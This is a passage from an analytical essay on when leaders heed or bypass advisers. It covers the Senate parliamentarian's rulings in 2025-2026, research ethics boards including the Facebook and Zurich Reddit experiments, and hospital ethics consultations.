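The next session covered $1 billion in security money for the White House complex, including $220 million for the ballroom Trump was building in place of the East Wing. MacDonough advised against that as well. By 19 May, *On the Hill* (Lee, 2026) was reporting that Republicans were redrafting the bill. They kept the enforcement money but dropped the ballroom money. *Senate Republicans drop Trump ballroom funding from immigration bill* (Ferris, 2026) reported that they formally removed it on 3 June.

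Republicans may have had to strip the $1 billion even without the parliamentarian's advice. Washington Examiner's *Republicans brush off Trump demand to oust nonpartisan Senate rulekeeper* (2026) had already noted that the party might have to do so because its own members didn't support the money. A vote on 4 June, recorded in the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2026), gives a rough idea of how many. Fifty-three senators, including seven Republicans, voted to waive the budget rules so that an amendment by the Democrat Jeff Merkley about the use of funds for the ballroom could proceed. The motion needed 60 votes, so it failed. But if those seven Republicans had voted against the $1 billion, only 46 would have remained to pass it.

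Some caution is needed here, since a senator can oppose the ballroom at less political risk once the money has gone. Republicans were also divided over a $1.776 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" at the Justice Department. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they missed Trump's 1 June deadline largely because of a revolt over the fund. The Senate passed the package by 52 to 47 shortly before 5 a.m. on 5 June.

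### "Immediately fire the Parliamentarian"

On 18 May Trump telephoned Thune to complain about the ballroom ruling. Two days later he asked publicly why Republicans had never replaced MacDonough, whom he accused of being "brutal" to them. On 8 June he wrote that Thune should "immediately fire the Parliamentarian", and also complained about her guidance on the party's voter identification bill. Some House Republicans joined in, including Derrick Van Orden, who called her an "unelected bureaucrat" and said she needed to be fired.

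Senior Republican senators rejected Trump's call to fire MacDonough almost at once. Susan Collins said MacDonough applied the rules fairly. Chuck Grassley noted that she had also ruled against Democrats during Biden's presidency, on immigration and the minimum wage. Ron Johnson, who wanted to abolish the filibuster, thought Trump was angry at the wrong target: "She's literally not the problem. The problem is we maintain the filibuster." Thune told reporters that the rulings "break both ways" and that the job needs "a fair referee". He also said, more bluntly, that Republicans didn't have the votes for the voting bill anyway (Penley, 2026, *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian*). Alan Frumin, her predecessor, defended MacDonough in a public radio interview with Nadworny and Parker (2026, *Former Senate Parliamentarian Alan Frumin defends his successor, Elizabeth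 MacDonough*).

Senator Roger Marshall also introduced a resolution in 2025 expressing the view that no parliamentarian should serve more than one six-year term, a limit that would have ended MacDonough's tenure years earlier. The Senate hasn't acted on it.

MacDonough was still in office in August, when Thompson Coburn described Thune as having "sidestepped" the president's demands. Her survival fits poorly with the prediction, in the table of conditions, that advisers whom the decision-maker can dismiss will soften their advice or lose their posts. She has repeatedly issued unwelcome rulings to leaders who could have removed her the same day. She might have ruled against even more if her job were secure, but nobody outside her office could know that.

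### The SAVE America Act

The voting bill mattered more to Trump than the ballroom. The SAVE America Act would require people to show documents proving their citizenship to register to vote and a photo ID to cast a ballot. It couldn't get 60 votes, so its supporters tried to pass it through reconciliation. MacDonough advised that it didn't qualify as drafted.

During the vote-a-rama on the immigration package, Republicans forced two votes on the SAVE America Act anyway. Both were on motions to waive the budget rules, which need 60 votes. Graham's amendment, which included provisions on other subjects, lost 48 to 50, with four Republicans against. Democracy Docket's *Senate rejects yet another GOP push to revive SAVE America Act* (2026) notes that it fell short of even a simple majority. Mike Lee then offered a version that *Immigration Amendments to S. 2*, a summary by NumbersUSA, which campaigns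 for lower immigration, describes as stripped to its "voter-eligibility core". The Senate Budget Committee's *Roll Call Vote* (2026) records the result as 50 to 49.

Lee therefore had a majority on paper. If the chair had ruled his amendment in order, the Democrats couldn't have found 60 votes to reverse the decision. The same 50 senators could then have added the core of Trump's favourite bill to the package, but nobody tried this.

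Trump next demanded a third reconciliation package that would combine $350 billion for defence with the SAVE America Act, Fox News reported, although some of the Act's strongest supporters doubted that this was possible. In July the House passed a framework for a smaller package, worth $95 billion. To make voting rules a budget item, it offered $10 billion over ten years to states that adopted parts of the Act. According to *House GOP's distrust of Senate clouds $95 billion reconciliation effort* (Green, 2026), several House Republicans feared that the Senate would remove the voting language and send the rest back, and they wanted assurances first. Trump told News From The States "Not really. No." when asked whether he would accept a compromise through reconciliation.

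Thune kept pointing to the vote count. When the White House press secretary said that Trump's patience was running out, Thune replied that she or somebody else should "get on the phone and get the votes" (Alic and Lim, 2026, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling*). Democracy Docket, a news site that opposes the SAVE America Act, counted three Republicans against the bill, enough to sink it with Mitch McConnell absent after a fall (*Desperate Trump threatens Thune amid unwavering Senate resistance to SAVE America Act*, 2026). The same article says Thune doubted that anything that got through the Byrd rule would satisfy Trump.

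The Senate broke for the summer after an overnight standoff and postponed the fight over the SAVE America Act until September, according to AP's *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026). In the November election the Democrats gained a net four seats, enough for at least a 51 to 49 majority in the Senate that meets in January 2027, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Vespa's *John Thune Seems to Forget Something About the Failed Push* (2026) reported on 11 November that Thune was defending his record on the bill against conservative critics. Five days later the Act had still not passed, and Senator John Kennedy was asking for one more attempt in the few weeks before the Republicans lost their majority, according to Vespa's *John Kennedy Wants One Last Crack at Passing the SAVE America Act*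 (2026).

### Referee or scapegoat

Thune explains this obedience by saying that both parties need a fair referee. But James Wallner, a former Senate aide now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Roll Call that senators "play a victim" and blame the parliamentarian for stopping things they only claim to want. "In reality, they just don't want to vote for the ballroom," he said. He pointed out that only senators, not MacDonough, can remove text from a bill.

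Thune and Wallner give different reasons why Senate leaders follow the parliamentarian's advice. In Thune's account, leaders would gain something real by overriding her, but her future value as a referee outweighs that gain. Wallner sees hardly any gain in overriding her, because the provision would have failed anyway or the leaders would have been glad to lose it.

The minimum wage and ballroom cases both fit Wallner's argument. In each case, the votes suggest that the majority party couldn't have passed the provision even with a favourable ruling, but the public argument was largely about MacDonough.

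The provider tax is poor evidence that leaders use the parliamentarian's rulings as an excuse to drop provisions they don't want. If they had wanted an excuse, they would have announced that the parliamentarian had killed the cut. Instead, they rewrote it until it passed, which suggests that they wanted the cut and accepted the parliamentarian's authority. But they never had to choose between the cut and obeying the ruling, because delaying the cut by a year let them comply and still keep most of it.

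The SAVE America Act is harder to place because its true support may well have been below the 50 votes Lee got. Everybody knew that the motion would fall short of 60, so a doubtful senator could vote for it to please the president's supporters at no risk. Collins voted against Graham's version and then for Lee's, and by late July Democracy Docket was counting her among the opponents. If all 50 votes were sincere, this would be the case Thune needs, a majority that wanted something, had the means to take it and held back. Still, Thune could easily have made MacDonough a scapegoat, and he mostly declined to. He said repeatedly in public that his own party lacked the votes.

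Thune's refusal to fire the parliamentarian doesn't show which account is right, because both predict it. She is useful as a scapegoat only while voters believe that she is independent and that her rulings bind senators. If Thune replaced her on Trump's orders, voters would assume that the new parliamentarian took instructions from the leadership, and senators could no longer use the rulings as an excuse.

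A third motive, which neither man stressed, is protecting the filibuster. If the chair could allow any policy into a reconciliation bill, almost any policy could pass with 50 votes instead of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Johnson's complaint implies as much. Senators who like the power that the filibuster gives to individuals and minorities have a reason to obey MacDonough even if they don't care whether she is fair.

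The private vote counts that party leaders take before a ruling would provide better evidence. If leaders with 50 firm votes for a provision still dropped it after unfavourable advice, and had no acceptable rewrite available, Thune's account or the filibuster motive would have to explain the decision. If they dropped provisions only when the count was already short, Wallner would be right. Researchers could also learn from favourable rulings, without access to private papers. Wallner's account implies that leaders will quietly drop some provisions that clear the Byrd bath, because they had been counting on an unfavourable ruling.

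The change of majority won't soon provide a clean test of whether the parliamentarian's advice is followed. Democrats will choose the next majority leader and could replace MacDonough, but they have little to gain by ignoring her advice before 2029 because Trump can veto whatever they pass through reconciliation.

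## The Senate parliamentarian: advice that was bypassed

In May 2025, Senate Republicans bypassed parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough's advice on California's vehicle-emission rules. About five weeks later, they agreed to rewrite their Medicaid cut to satisfy her. The party, its leader and the parliamentarian were the same both times, so something else must explain the difference.

### What counts as a rule

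The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new federal regulation by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which then goes to the president. For a limited period after an agency reports a rule to Congress, senators can't filibuster such a resolution, so a simple majority is enough. But the Act doesn't name anyone to decide whether an agency's action is a "rule".

Agencies sometimes failed to report actions that looked very much like rules, so members of Congress began asking for the opinion of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for them. If the GAO thought an unreported action was a rule, the parliamentarian accepted that view and the fast procedure became available. Reynolds, in *The Senate’s Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act*, counts eight of these opinions in the first ten years and 13 in 2023.

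Federal law normally prevents states from setting their own emission standards for cars. California can do so if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy its standards. California's latest car rule required 35 percent of new cars sold in the state for model year 2026 to be able to run on electricity, rising to 100 percent by 2035. Twelve other states had adopted the rule.

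In 2023 Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, asked the GAO whether an earlier California waiver was a rule. The GAO answered that it was an order deciding a particular case, and that even if it were a rule, it would fall under an exemption for rules that apply only to particular parties. In February 2025 President Trump's EPA nevertheless sent Congress three newer waivers as rules, although the Biden officials who drafted them had written in the documents that the waivers weren't rules. Three Democratic senators asked the GAO about the newer waivers, and it replied that its 2023 reasoning still applied.

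Both parties then argued the point before MacDonough. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections*, described written memoranda, oral arguments and questions to both sides, with nobody from the GAO in the room. MacDonough advised that the resolutions against the waivers did not qualify for the fast procedure.

### The votes of 21 May

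Thune had ruled out overriding the parliamentarian that January, saying it would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster", a remark Schumer later read out on the Senate floor. According to Reynolds, some Republican senators were also nervous about openly ignoring her. That made the two obvious methods unattractive. The senator in the chair could have declared that the waivers were rules, or the chair could have followed MacDonough's advice and the majority could have voted to reverse the ruling.

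Thune started with a different resolution, which cancelled a safety regulation for hydrogen-powered vehicles. The regulation was undoubtedly a rule, so the Act's ten-hour limit on debate applied. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2025) records what followed.

Thune first raised a point of order that points of order were allowed. One part of the Act waives all points of order against a disapproval resolution, while another provides for appeals from the chair's decisions, and Reynolds thinks the confusion is at least plausibly real. Capito, who was presiding, had requested the GAO's 2023 opinion and had also introduced a resolution against the California rule. She announced that the Senate had never considered Thune's question and put it to a vote instead of ruling on it herself.

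Schumer tried to kill the question and lost 46 to 52. He then proposed recesses of 90, 60, 30, 15 and 10 minutes, and finally an adjournment, and lost every time. The Senate voted 51 to 46 that points of order were allowed.

Thune's second point of order mattered more. Under it, a disapproval resolution gets the fast procedure if it meets the requirements of the relevant section of the Act, or if the GAO has found the agency's action to be a rule. Capito also put this to the Senate, and it passed by the same vote of 51 to 46. Among the senators present, all Republicans voted for both points and all members of the Democratic caucus voted against them.

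Neither question mentioned California. The Senate then took up the resolution against the car waiver under the new precedent and passed it 51 to 44, according to WBHM's *Senate overrules parliamentarian and votes to undo California EV rule*. Resolutions against two waivers for trucks followed.

Presiding officers rarely submit a point of order to the Senate. They are most likely to do so when no rule or precedent covers the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025). Senators can usually debate a submitted question at length, so reaching a decision may require 60 votes. Thune also avoided this obstacle by raising his points of order when debate was already limited.

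### Correcting the GAO, or overruling the parliamentarian

Thune argued that the Senate was correcting the GAO. In the past, he said, an agency only had to submit a rule for the fast procedure to be available, and the GAO dealt only with actions that agencies had failed to submit. According to Thune, this was the first time the GAO had intervened to declare that an action submitted as a rule was not a rule. Capito had earlier taken the same position, saying in Axios' *Senate GOP to bypass key rulemaker on California's EPA waiver*, "I don't characterize it as overturning the parliamentarian." Senator John Cornyn called the step "a narrow precedent with regard to GAO's opinion".

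The history partly supports Thune. The GAO had told the three Democrats that it doesn't normally issue decisions on actions that agencies have submitted as rules, and the Act doesn't put it in charge of the definition. But the GAO had no power over the Senate floor, where the obstacle was MacDonough's advice to the chair. When Schumer asked whether she had advised that the California resolutions didn't qualify, Capito confirmed that "such advice was given". Anyone who thought the GAO should have stayed out of it also had to think that MacDonough was wrong to rely on its reasoning, which is a respectable position but amounts to disputing her ruling.

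Whitehouse told the Senate that blaming the GAO or MacDonough was "to mistake the referee for the player who committed the foul". The foul he meant was submitting a waiver to Congress as if it were a rule.

Thune also cited a vote from the previous year, when the chair had asked the Senate whether a resolution qualified for fast treatment under the War Powers Act and nobody had objected. In *Recap and Implications of Senate Republicans Going Nuclear on the CRA*, a memo to fellow Democrats, Senator Padilla of California (2025) answered that the parliamentarian had declined to decide the earlier question because it depended on facts about "hostilities". In 2025 she had given an answer. That difference seems decisive, because a chair who submits a question to the Senate bypasses the parliamentarian only if she has already answered it.

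The new precedent also narrowed her role. Neither the GAO nor the parliamentarian can now block the fast procedure for an action that an agency submits as a rule, though a GAO opinion can still make the procedure available for an action that an agency failed to submit. Two days before the vote, Padilla had warned in *Overturning the Senate Parliamentarian* (2025) that an administration could use this change to send Congress broadcast licences or vaccine approvals, including ones dating back to 1996. Whitehouse promised that Democrats would use the precedent too.

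Republicans could have attacked the waivers in other ways. The first Trump administration withdrew one in 2019 through the EPA's own procedures, but that led to a long court fight, and the Biden administration reversed the decision before the courts settled it. Congress faced much less legal risk because the Act bars judicial review of what Congress does under it and, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, courts generally refuse to examine how the two chambers passed a law.

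The main deterrent was retaliation, but Thune had reasons to expect that Democrats would change the rules anyway, which gave him less to lose by acting first. He told the Senate he suspected them of wanting cover to abolish the filibuster the next time they were in power. Most of them had voted in 2022 to let a voting-rights bill pass by simple majority, and Padilla acknowledges that he did.

### Who chooses the tax baseline

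A month later Republicans wanted to use reconciliation to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent. The cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, and the Byrd rule forbids provisions that add to deficits after the years a bill covers. Whether the extension added to deficits depended on the baseline, the forecast against which the bill was compared. The usual baseline follows current law, under which the cuts expire, so extending them costs money, whereas a "current policy" baseline assumes the cuts continue and treats the extension as free.

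The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, compared the Finance Committee's part of the bill with both its usual baseline and current policy. Compared with the usual baseline, it would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034, and more in later years. Compared with current policy, it would reduce deficits by about $507 billion, according to Mike Crapo, the committee's chairman.

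Graham, as chairman of the Budget Committee, chose current policy as the baseline. He relied on the budget resolution the Senate had already passed and on past practice. He pointed out that a Democratic chairman had changed the baseline for a farm bill in 2008 and that Bernie Sanders had done something similar in 2022. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that no chairman had ever used this power in reconciliation.

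It is harder to establish whether anyone asked MacDonough to rule. Axios reported that in the spring Republicans argued they didn't need her approval to put the baseline into their budget resolution. Reynolds says this sidestepped her, because senators might once have consulted her on such a matter. In June, Graham denied that anyone was overruling MacDonough. According to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate she had said "it was up to the Budget chairman to set the baseline". If that is accurate, she advised on who could choose the baseline but not on whether Graham's choice was sound. MacDonough has not given her own account in public.

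On the floor, Thune raised points of order against his own party's bill, probably so that the chair would reject them and set a precedent. The chair explained that section 312 of the Budget Act bases budget figures on the Budget Committee's estimates, and that he would find a violation only if the committee asserted one through its chairman, Graham, who had set the baseline himself.

Democrats appealed twice, and the Senate upheld the chair by 53 to 47 both times. Republicans could have lost a dozen senators each time and still won, because they needed only 41 votes to uphold the chair, whereas in May they had needed a majority of those voting.

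The baseline dispute is a weaker example of bypass than the waivers. In the spring Republicans avoided asking a question they might have been expected to ask, but by June they could cite section 312 and, if Graham was right, MacDonough's own advice. Section 312 doesn't settle the dispute, however, because it gives the committee control over estimates, which does not necessarily include the power to assume that an expiring law will continue.

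### What the count of reversals leaves out

Padilla's first memo cites a count by the Congressional Research Service, which found 35 votes since 1965 in which the Senate reversed its presiding officer, only six of them in the last 30 years. Nineteen of the 35 took place before 1995 and concerned whether amendments were relevant or whether senators could write new policy into spending bills. Those bills still needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Padilla considers the reversals fairly unimportant.

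The count covers all reversals of the chair, including those in which senators sided with the parliamentarian. In 1969, for example, Vice President Hubert Humphrey ignored the parliamentarian's advice in a dispute over how many votes it took to end a debate, and the Senate reversed him.

Commentators often name Vice President Nelson Rockefeller as another who ignored the parliamentarian. In 1975, in a later round of the same dispute, he put the central question to the Senate and announced how he would interpret the result. Senators went along at first, but within weeks they reversed the precedent and agreed on the compromise that produced today's 60-vote threshold. Capito used the same basic method 50 years later, though her precedent has lasted longer.

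The count also omits the May 2025 votes, because Capito never made a ruling on California for the Senate to reverse. A majority that always avoided rulings this way could repeatedly disregard the parliamentarian without raising the count.

Most of the well-known reversals concerned nominations. In 2013 Democrats lowered the threshold for ending debate on all nominees except those for the Supreme Court, and in 2017 Republicans extended the change to the Supreme Court. The Intercept quotes a 2018 speech in which MacDonough recalled working with groups of senators from both parties to prevent the 2013 change, and warning of "nuclear winter". The chair followed her advice, the majority reversed the ruling, and she felt it as "a stinging defeat". The article objects that an adviser has no ruling to overturn. It is hostile to MacDonough, but her own account suggests that she tried to prevent an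 override as well as advising on the rules.

Republicans changed the confirmation rules again in September 2025 so that they could confirm many nominees at once. Thune offered a resolution listing 48 nominees, and on 11 September he raised a point of order that a simple majority could end debate on it. The chair ruled against him. Republicans needed that ruling in order to overturn it, and the Senate did so by 53 to 45. Six days later, it repeated the manoeuvre for the vote on the nominees themselves. *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that the steps resembled those of 2013 and 2017, and that the new procedure excludes federal judges and 21 of the most senior posts.

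The count of reversals therefore includes two from September and none from May. Yet in May Republicans set aside advice they had argued against unsuccessfully, while in September the unfavourable ruling was part of their plan.

Leaders have also replaced the parliamentarian, which doesn't appear in any count of votes. According to Padilla, the Republican leader Bob Dole did so in 1995, and the new parliamentarian then changed the rules on reconciliation. A later Republican leader, Trent Lott, dismissed that parliamentarian, Robert Dove, in 2001 after rulings that limited what the party could pass through reconciliation.

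Roll Call attributes much of the turnover in those years to personal working relationships, although the sequence looks like straightforward punishment. Lott also chose Alan Frumin, whom Dole had removed, as the successor, and a leader who only wanted a compliant adviser would probably have chosen someone else.

### Why the waivers and not Medicaid

Republicans bypassed MacDonough on the waivers in May 2025 but obeyed her on Medicaid in June. Her personal reputation, Thune's power to dismiss her and the near-zero risk of punishment by a court were the same both times, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

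Large stakes alone do not explain when Republicans disobeyed MacDonough. Most of the savings in the tax bill came from Medicaid, according to Good Morning America, but Republicans did not defy her in June. They did bypass her advice on California's waivers, which did nothing to pay for the party's main legislation, though oil companies and carmakers had lobbied hard against the state's rules.

However, the gain from an override (G in the inequality) depends on what the Senate would have lost by obeying. Following the advice on the provider tax meant a redraft and a year's delay. By that measure, the Senate had more to gain from an override in May, because no redraft could turn a waiver into a rule, and following the advice would have meant giving up the fast procedure altogether.

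Republicans were also more united in May. None voted against either of Thune's points of order, whereas several had doubts about the provider tax. The day before MacDonough's advice became public, the leadership had proposed a $15 billion fund for rural health care to soften the cut (WBHM, *Medicaid changes don’t meet Senate rules in ‘big, beautiful bill’ says parliamentarian*). According to the Washington Times, the Medicaid changes mattered more to the party's fiscal hawks than to Trump.

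The available workarounds also differed. In May, Thune had a method that let nervous senators deny they had overruled anyone. In theory, the chair could have submitted a Byrd rule question to the Senate in the same way, and Padilla and the Eno Center for Transportation warned that this might come next. But the Senate has applied the Byrd rule for decades, so a presiding officer could hardly have claimed that the Senate had never considered such a question.

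The table of predictions links vague rules to reinterpretation, but who decides is a better predictor here than how clear the rule is. The Byrd rule's "merely incidental" test is extremely vague, yet Republicans accepted MacDonough's reading of the Byrd rule. They got around the Congressional Review Act's definition of a rule, which is at least as precise. Senators of both parties were used to taking Byrd rule disputes to the parliamentarian. The Review Act doesn't specify who decides what counts as a rule, and section 312 gave Republicans an argument that the tax baseline was Graham's to set. Republicans bypassed MacDonough, or didn't ask her, where they could dispute her authority to settle the question.

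Fear of weakening the filibuster also fits these events fairly well. The May precedent lets a majority cancel executive branch actions, but not pass a minimum wage or voting law. It is useful mainly when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, since presidents will rarely sign away their own administration's rules. Overriding the Byrd rule would have put far more of the filibuster at risk. September also fits, because Republicans openly reversed the chair on nominations, where the 60-vote threshold was already gone.

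The tax baseline fits less well. It greatly expanded what a majority can do by letting 50 senators make trillions of dollars in tax cuts permanent, yet Republicans who cared about minority rights didn't object.

The best explanation is that Republicans bypassed MacDonough when following her advice would have meant losing the whole measure and they could get around it while denying that they had overruled her. They followed her advice when redrafting would keep most of what they wanted. Concern for the filibuster better explains the method they chose in May, since a party that only wanted to win could have overruled the chair in a single vote.

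The SAVE America Act received 50 votes in the Senate in 2026. No acceptable redraft existed, yet Republicans did not try to bypass or override the parliamentarian's advice. If those votes were sincere, the filibuster may have mattered more than this account allows.

We can't tell from two cases which of these causes mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured a bypass in May and obedience in June. The two decisions also weren't independent. The criticism in May gave Republican leaders an extra reason to be seen obeying in June, and senators who had just strained one rule may have been reluctant to strain another. It would be most useful to know what Thune would have done if MacDonough had also rejected the later start date, but she didn't reject it.

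## Ethics review boards in research and hospitals

Senate leaders can override or bypass their parliamentarian, but American universities and hospitals have less freedom with the committees that review their experiments on people, called institutional review boards (IRBs). When federal rules cover a study, an IRB's refusal is binding, though many people think of IRBs as advisory.

### What an IRB can block

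The current text of the main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*. An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, require changes or reject it. The institution's officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. eCFR's *Review by institution* contains the same provision for research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

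Officials can therefore be stricter than the board but never more lenient. The board must give written reasons for a rejection and let the researcher respond, so a dean who thinks it has made a foolish mistake can argue with it. But the dean cannot lawfully override the board, however valuable the study. The board can also suspend an ongoing study if the researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

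Anyone who wants to avoid review by an institutional review board (IRB) has to argue that the study never needed its approval. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Its definition of research excludes journalism, public health surveillance and some intelligence work. The head of a federal department has the final say on whether the rules cover a particular activity, and can waive them for a whole class of studies. The department normally has to publish a notice justifying the waiver, so for departments the system resembles comply or explain.

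When the board weighs a study's risks, it is also not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn, such as effects on public policy. Even if it thinks the findings would do great harm in the world, it has to leave that harm out of its assessment.

### Facebook's mood experiment

Facebook once altered the News Feeds of hundreds of thousands of users to see whether emotions spread online. Users who were shown fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts, and those shown fewer negative posts did the opposite. The changes were slight, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, but the paper caused an outcry when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in June 2014. Users had consented only by accepting Facebook's standard terms, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

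Adam Kramer of Facebook wrote the paper with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study. Cornell's IRB decided that it didn't need to review Hancock's work. A university statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* explained that Facebook had run the experiment independently. Hancock had seen only the results, never the underlying data, so the board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people. The statement also acknowledged that the Cornell researchers had taken part in "initial discussions". The Common Rule didn't apply to Facebook because it was a private company experimenting for its own purposes. Kramer referred to "internal review practices" at the company.

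Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, seems to have thought that Cornell had approved it. Retraction Watch quotes her as recalling that the authors' letter claimed IRB approval for a "pre-existing dataset". If she remembered the letter correctly, it claimed approval when the board had decided only that the study was outside its remit.

The journal required its authors to follow the Common Rule, whoever employed them. It acknowledged in an expression of concern that the data collection might not have fully met the standards for informed consent and opting out. By then the experiment was over, and the journal did not retract the paper.

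The Facebook case fits the prediction that people bypass an adviser, or in this case a board with a veto, when they legally can. It is weaker evidence that anyone was trying to avoid review. Facebook had no duty to ask an IRB, and because it routinely adjusted its feed, it may not have thought of this adjustment as different. The Cornell board was asked about one professor's role and may well have answered that question correctly, but its answer left the experiment without an independent reviewer.

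### Zurich, where the committee could only advise

In April 2024 researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee that had no veto. They planned four studies of whether artificial intelligence could reduce polarisation in political arguments, including one that would use chatbots in online forums. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

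The researchers went ahead with the study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling users that some of the replies came from a machine. When the forum's moderators disclosed this in April 2025, the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit responded with legal demands. A university spokesperson told 404 Media, in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, that the committee's recommendations were not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own work.

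The committee had identified the points that later caused the trouble. But "as much as possible" was a weak instruction. Telling people they were arguing with a chatbot could have ruined the experiment, so a researcher could easily conclude that very little was possible. A US board with authority over the same study could have withheld approval until it was satisfied, although it might not have, since the Common Rule lets boards waive informed consent in some circumstances.

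### Advice at the bedside

Hospital ethics committees mostly deal with patient care rather than research. A family may want doctors to keep a dying relative on a ventilator when the doctors think it pointless, or nobody may know who should speak for an unconscious patient. A committee or a single ethics consultant talks to the people involved and often recommends a course of action, but the doctors and the patient or family usually still decide.

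Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known trial of this service in 2003. They studied 551 intensive care patients at the centre of conflicts over values in seven US hospitals, randomly assigning 278 to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care. According to the AHRQ, the federal health research agency that supported the trial, the consultant explained the ethical issues in plain terms and discussed the patient's wishes and prospects. The consultant then either helped carry out any agreement between the parties or looked for ways to settle the disagreement.

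Ethics consultations mainly affected patients who died before leaving hospital. Those in the consultation group averaged 8.66 days in hospital, compared with 11.62 in the other group, and 6.42 days in intensive care, compared with 7.86. They also spent 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator, according to Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. Overall death rates didn't differ between the groups, which countered the fear that consultants would talk families into "pulling the plug". About 87 percent of the staff, patients and relatives interviewed found the consultations helpful.

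This is good evidence that consultations made a difference, but it doesn't establish that anyone obeyed the consultant. Treatment may have ended sooner because the family and the doctors finally met to talk. The comparison also covers only patients who died, whom the researchers couldn't identify at the start, so randomisation protects it less well against bias than it would a comparison of all patients. Fewer days of treatment is an improvement only if the patient wouldn't have wanted more.

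*To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) came closer to measuring whether people follow the advice. The study covered 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan and reported success in 85 percent of the group assigned to ethics consultation, against 24 percent of those receiving usual care. However, success was defined differently in the two groups. According to *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review of 48 studies, a consultation counted as successful if the parties followed any of the options that the consultant considered morally acceptable. In the usual-care group, the family and the medical team had to agree on the goals of treatment. If a consultant accepts three out of four possible courses, the parties are unlikely to go against the advice.

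A Norwegian survey in the same review gives better evidence about deference. People who had used the ethics committees of 19 hospitals gave them an average score of 4.96, apparently out of 5, for treating everyone with respect, but only 2.46 for whether the discussion had changed their opinion. Clinicians found the committees most useful for getting support for their decisions. In separate interviews, some Norwegian doctors said they had sought a committee's moral backing for decisions they had already made, and others wanted to share the responsibility.

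Much of this looks like fairly innocent blame shifting, since a doctor who must decide whether to let a patient die has good reasons to want to share the responsibility. The low score for changed opinions may also come partly from clinicians who had no firm opinion to change, but these studies still contain little evidence of deference.

Doctors can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a staff survey at a US academic medical centre, some respondents said they would not call the ethics service again, for reasons that included disagreement with its recommendations. Others complained that the consultants varied in quality or gave no specific recommendation.

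Hospitals could involve an ethicist automatically instead of waiting for someone to request one. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days. Some were randomly assigned to have an ethicist join their case without a request. Bell and colleagues report that satisfaction with the hospital was about the same whether or not the ethicist took part, so the unrequested involvement doesn't seem to have bothered people much.

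Nobody can give a general compliance rate for hospital ethics advice, because the studies differ too much in method and many ethics services don't always issue advice that a doctor could follow or reject. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, examined more than ten years of consultations at a German university hospital where the ethicists mainly guided the discussion and did not have to make a recommendation. They found an "astonishing lack of evidence" in the field, even about how often ethicists make recommendations.

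### Advisers who can see the results

A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, monitors a clinical trial while it is running. In many large trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) don't know who is receiving the treatment and who is receiving a placebo. But the committee's doctors and statisticians can compare the groups. They meet in private and recommend that the sponsor continue the trial, change it or stop it. They usually don't share the figures with the sponsor, so that it remains "blind".

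The sponsor can lawfully reject the recommendation, but to argue against it properly, it would need to see the results. Once its staff know which group is doing better, they might influence the rest of the trial, or regulators might suspect that they had. If the sponsor continues without looking, it overrules people who have seen important results that it hasn't. The two sides therefore usually talk before the sponsor decides, sometimes through a few senior people at the sponsor who see the data and then stay out of running the trial.

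A blind sponsor can hardly estimate G, the term in the inequality for its gain from an override. It also faces a legal constraint, because an IRB that learns of unexpected serious harm can suspend its approval. By contrast, a Senate leader can read the Byrd rule and judge whether the parliamentarian has misread it, so expertise should produce more deference in a drug trial than on the Senate floor.

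A committee has less control over what the sponsor tells the public. On 22 March 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in a trial with about 30,000 participants. It added that the independent safety monitoring board had found no serious side effects, according to OPB's *US AstraZeneca results may have included outdated info* (2021). Late that day the board told the company that it was concerned about the announcement. It also told two federal agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority.

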